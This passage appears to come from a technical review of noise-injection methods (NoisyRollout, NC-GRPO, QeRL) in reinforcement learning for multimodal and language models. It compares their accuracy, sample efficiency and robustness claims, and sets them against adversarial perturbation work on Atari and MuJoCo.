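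Liu and colleagues measured the diversity of answers to 256 training problems by converting the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculating how far apart the lists were. Early in training, the noise raised diversity about as much as increasing the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2. Later, diversity with noise fell below the baseline's. The higher temperature gave an average accuracy of 56.7% across all six benchmarks, compared with 58.5% for NoisyRollout and 56.2% for the baseline, so the amount of diversity doesn't explain the whole gain.

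Their claim about sample efficiency partly relies on other groups' models, which trained on more data but also differed in method. A comparison within their own experiments is more useful:

| Answers per problem | GRPO: geometry / other benchmarks | NoisyRollout: geometry / other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.6 / 56.8 | 51.7 / 58.3 |
| 12 | 52.0 / 57.2 | 54.9 / 59.2 |
| 16 | 54.7 / 57.5 | 54.7 / 58.9 |

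On the other benchmarks, NoisyRollout with 8 answers beat GRPO with 16. On geometry, it needed 12 answers to match GRPO with 16. Both results show a saving in samples, but they measure final accuracy rather than the number of steps needed to reach a threshold.

The claim of greater robustness is inferred from scores on the five other benchmarks, which show that the model handles unfamiliar problems better, not that it handles noisy images better.

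Too much noise abruptly eliminated the benefit. Geometry accuracy rose from 51.4% without noise to 54.9% at a noise setting of 500, then fell to 39.6% at 550, about the same as before reinforcement learning. At 600, training diverged. The noisy images had become so hard to read that answers based on them earned almost no reward.

The noise also has to decrease during training. When Liu and colleagues held it constant, geometry accuracy dropped sharply around step 45 and finished at 43.9%. They attribute this to a growing mismatch between the answers the model writes from noisy images and those it would write from clean ones. Cropping or rotating the images instead of adding noise made training diverge, as did subtracting 0.1 from the reward of every noisy answer.

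### Noise in the first token

Jerge and colleagues repeated the NoisyRollout experiment with the same model and training problems, using 60 training steps and stricter automatic scoring. They reproduced the gain on unfamiliar problems, where average accuracy rose from 52.0% to 56.2%, though most of the increase came from one benchmark, WeMath. The original gain on geometry did not recur. Accuracy there went from 52.9% to 52.1%, a difference within the variation between runs.

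Their own method, NC-GRPO, adds noise to the model's last hidden layer while it reads the prompt. At a setting of 0.2, the noise is about a fifth as large as the layer's output. The noise affects only the choice of the first token, because the model generates later tokens from stored values that contain no noise. It stays near full strength for the first 30 steps, falls to half by step 40 and is almost gone by step 50.

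NC-GRPO scored 53.0% on the other benchmarks at a setting of 0.2 and 53.5% at 0.5, but only 50.7% at 0.4, below ordinary GRPO. Most of these results come from single runs, although a second run at 0.2 also beat the baseline, by 0.7 points.

Ordinary GRPO, the baseline, may also have sampled fewer answers than NC-GRPO. Jerge and colleagues list 6 answers per pass and 12 for methods with two passes, which suggests that the baseline used 6. If so, some of NC-GRPO's gain may come from the extra answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, doubling the answers from 8 to 16 raised ordinary GRPO's score on the other benchmarks by 0.7 points.

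Training reward rose no faster than with ordinary GRPO, which is evidence against faster learning. Jerge and colleagues infer the role of diversity from an ablation in which half of the noisy answers used the exact opposite of the other half's noise. Accuracy fell to 50.1%, which they take as evidence that the noise has to be independent, though they acknowledge that the pairing may instead have weakened the training signal. Their evidence for robustness again comes from unfamiliar problems and tests of whether the model describes things that aren't in an image.

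At the 0.5 setting, the model did slightly but significantly worse on tests of general ability. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gained nothing on average from noise of 0.2.

### Noise from rounded weights

In *QeRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA, MIT and two other universities studied a source of noise that requires less compute. They rounded the model's weights to 4 bits and trained a small set of additional weights. The rounding errors act like parameter noise but don't change during training, so the researchers also added random noise whose standard deviation fell from 0.01 to 0.0005.

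The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training with GRPO. NF4, MXFP4 and NVFP4 are formats for storing a weight in 4 bits.

| Weights | Model with 3 billion weights | Model with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 76.1 | 88.1 |
| NF4 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| MXFP4 | 73.4 | 86.4 |
| NVFP4 | 83.3 | 88.5 |
| NVFP4 with added noise | 83.7 | 90.8 |

Only NVFP4 beat the 16-bit baseline here, although the paper describes 4-bit models as consistently better than 16-bit ones, so rounding noise doesn't help in general. The added noise didn't always help either. With a harder set of training problems, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks from 37.0% to 36.4% but raised the 32-billion-parameter model's from 41.4% to 45.6%.

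The researchers found higher entropy with 4-bit weights, especially early in training, and faster learning. On the harder problems, the 4-bit 7-billion-weight model's reward rose rapidly within about 200 steps, compared with more than 500 for the 16-bit version. But the 4-bit model used twice the learning rate, and *QeRL* reports only a marginal advantage when both used the lower rate. The 16-bit model became unstable at higher rates, so the noise may have helped by making larger updates safe. Better exploration is a possible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The researchers didn't test robustness to new perturbations.

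Two papers apply noise to the weights more deliberately. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) proposes perturbing the weights before the model writes an answer, so that the change stays consistent throughout the answer, much as Plappert and colleagues did for whole episodes. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) adapts the noise during training and reports that this can speed up convergence without sampling more answers. The collapse that Wang and colleagues found with weight noise therefore doesn't rule out the approach, though it shows that the approach can fail badly.

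### Differences from Atari and MuJoCo

These experiments mostly use random noise, which is a much weaker test than an adversary. Wang and colleagues found that training survived random noise of 0.1 in every channel but collapsed in their SAM baseline when the adversarial perturbation had a total size of 0.1, so they cut the perturbation to 0.005. In a network with 10,000 channels, the random noise would have a total size of about 10, a hundred times that of the perturbation that caused the collapse.

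The models had also learned a great deal before the noise began. The 7-billion-parameter model in the QeRL experiments already solved 76% of the GSM8K problems, so it received useful rewards from the start. As with RADIAL-DQN's fine-tuning, success at this stage is little evidence that an agent could find its first reward under noise. The algorithm can also sample another answer to the same prompt at any time, whereas an Atari agent normally has to play its way back to a difficult situation.

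The researchers chose the amount of noise by experiment, and NoisyRollout, NC-GRPO and QeRL all reduced it as training went on. Reducing the noise suits exploration, which matters less once a model has found good answers, but a defence may need to keep the noise until training ends. Only SPrPO increased its noise during training, and it is also the only one of the four methods tested under perturbation.
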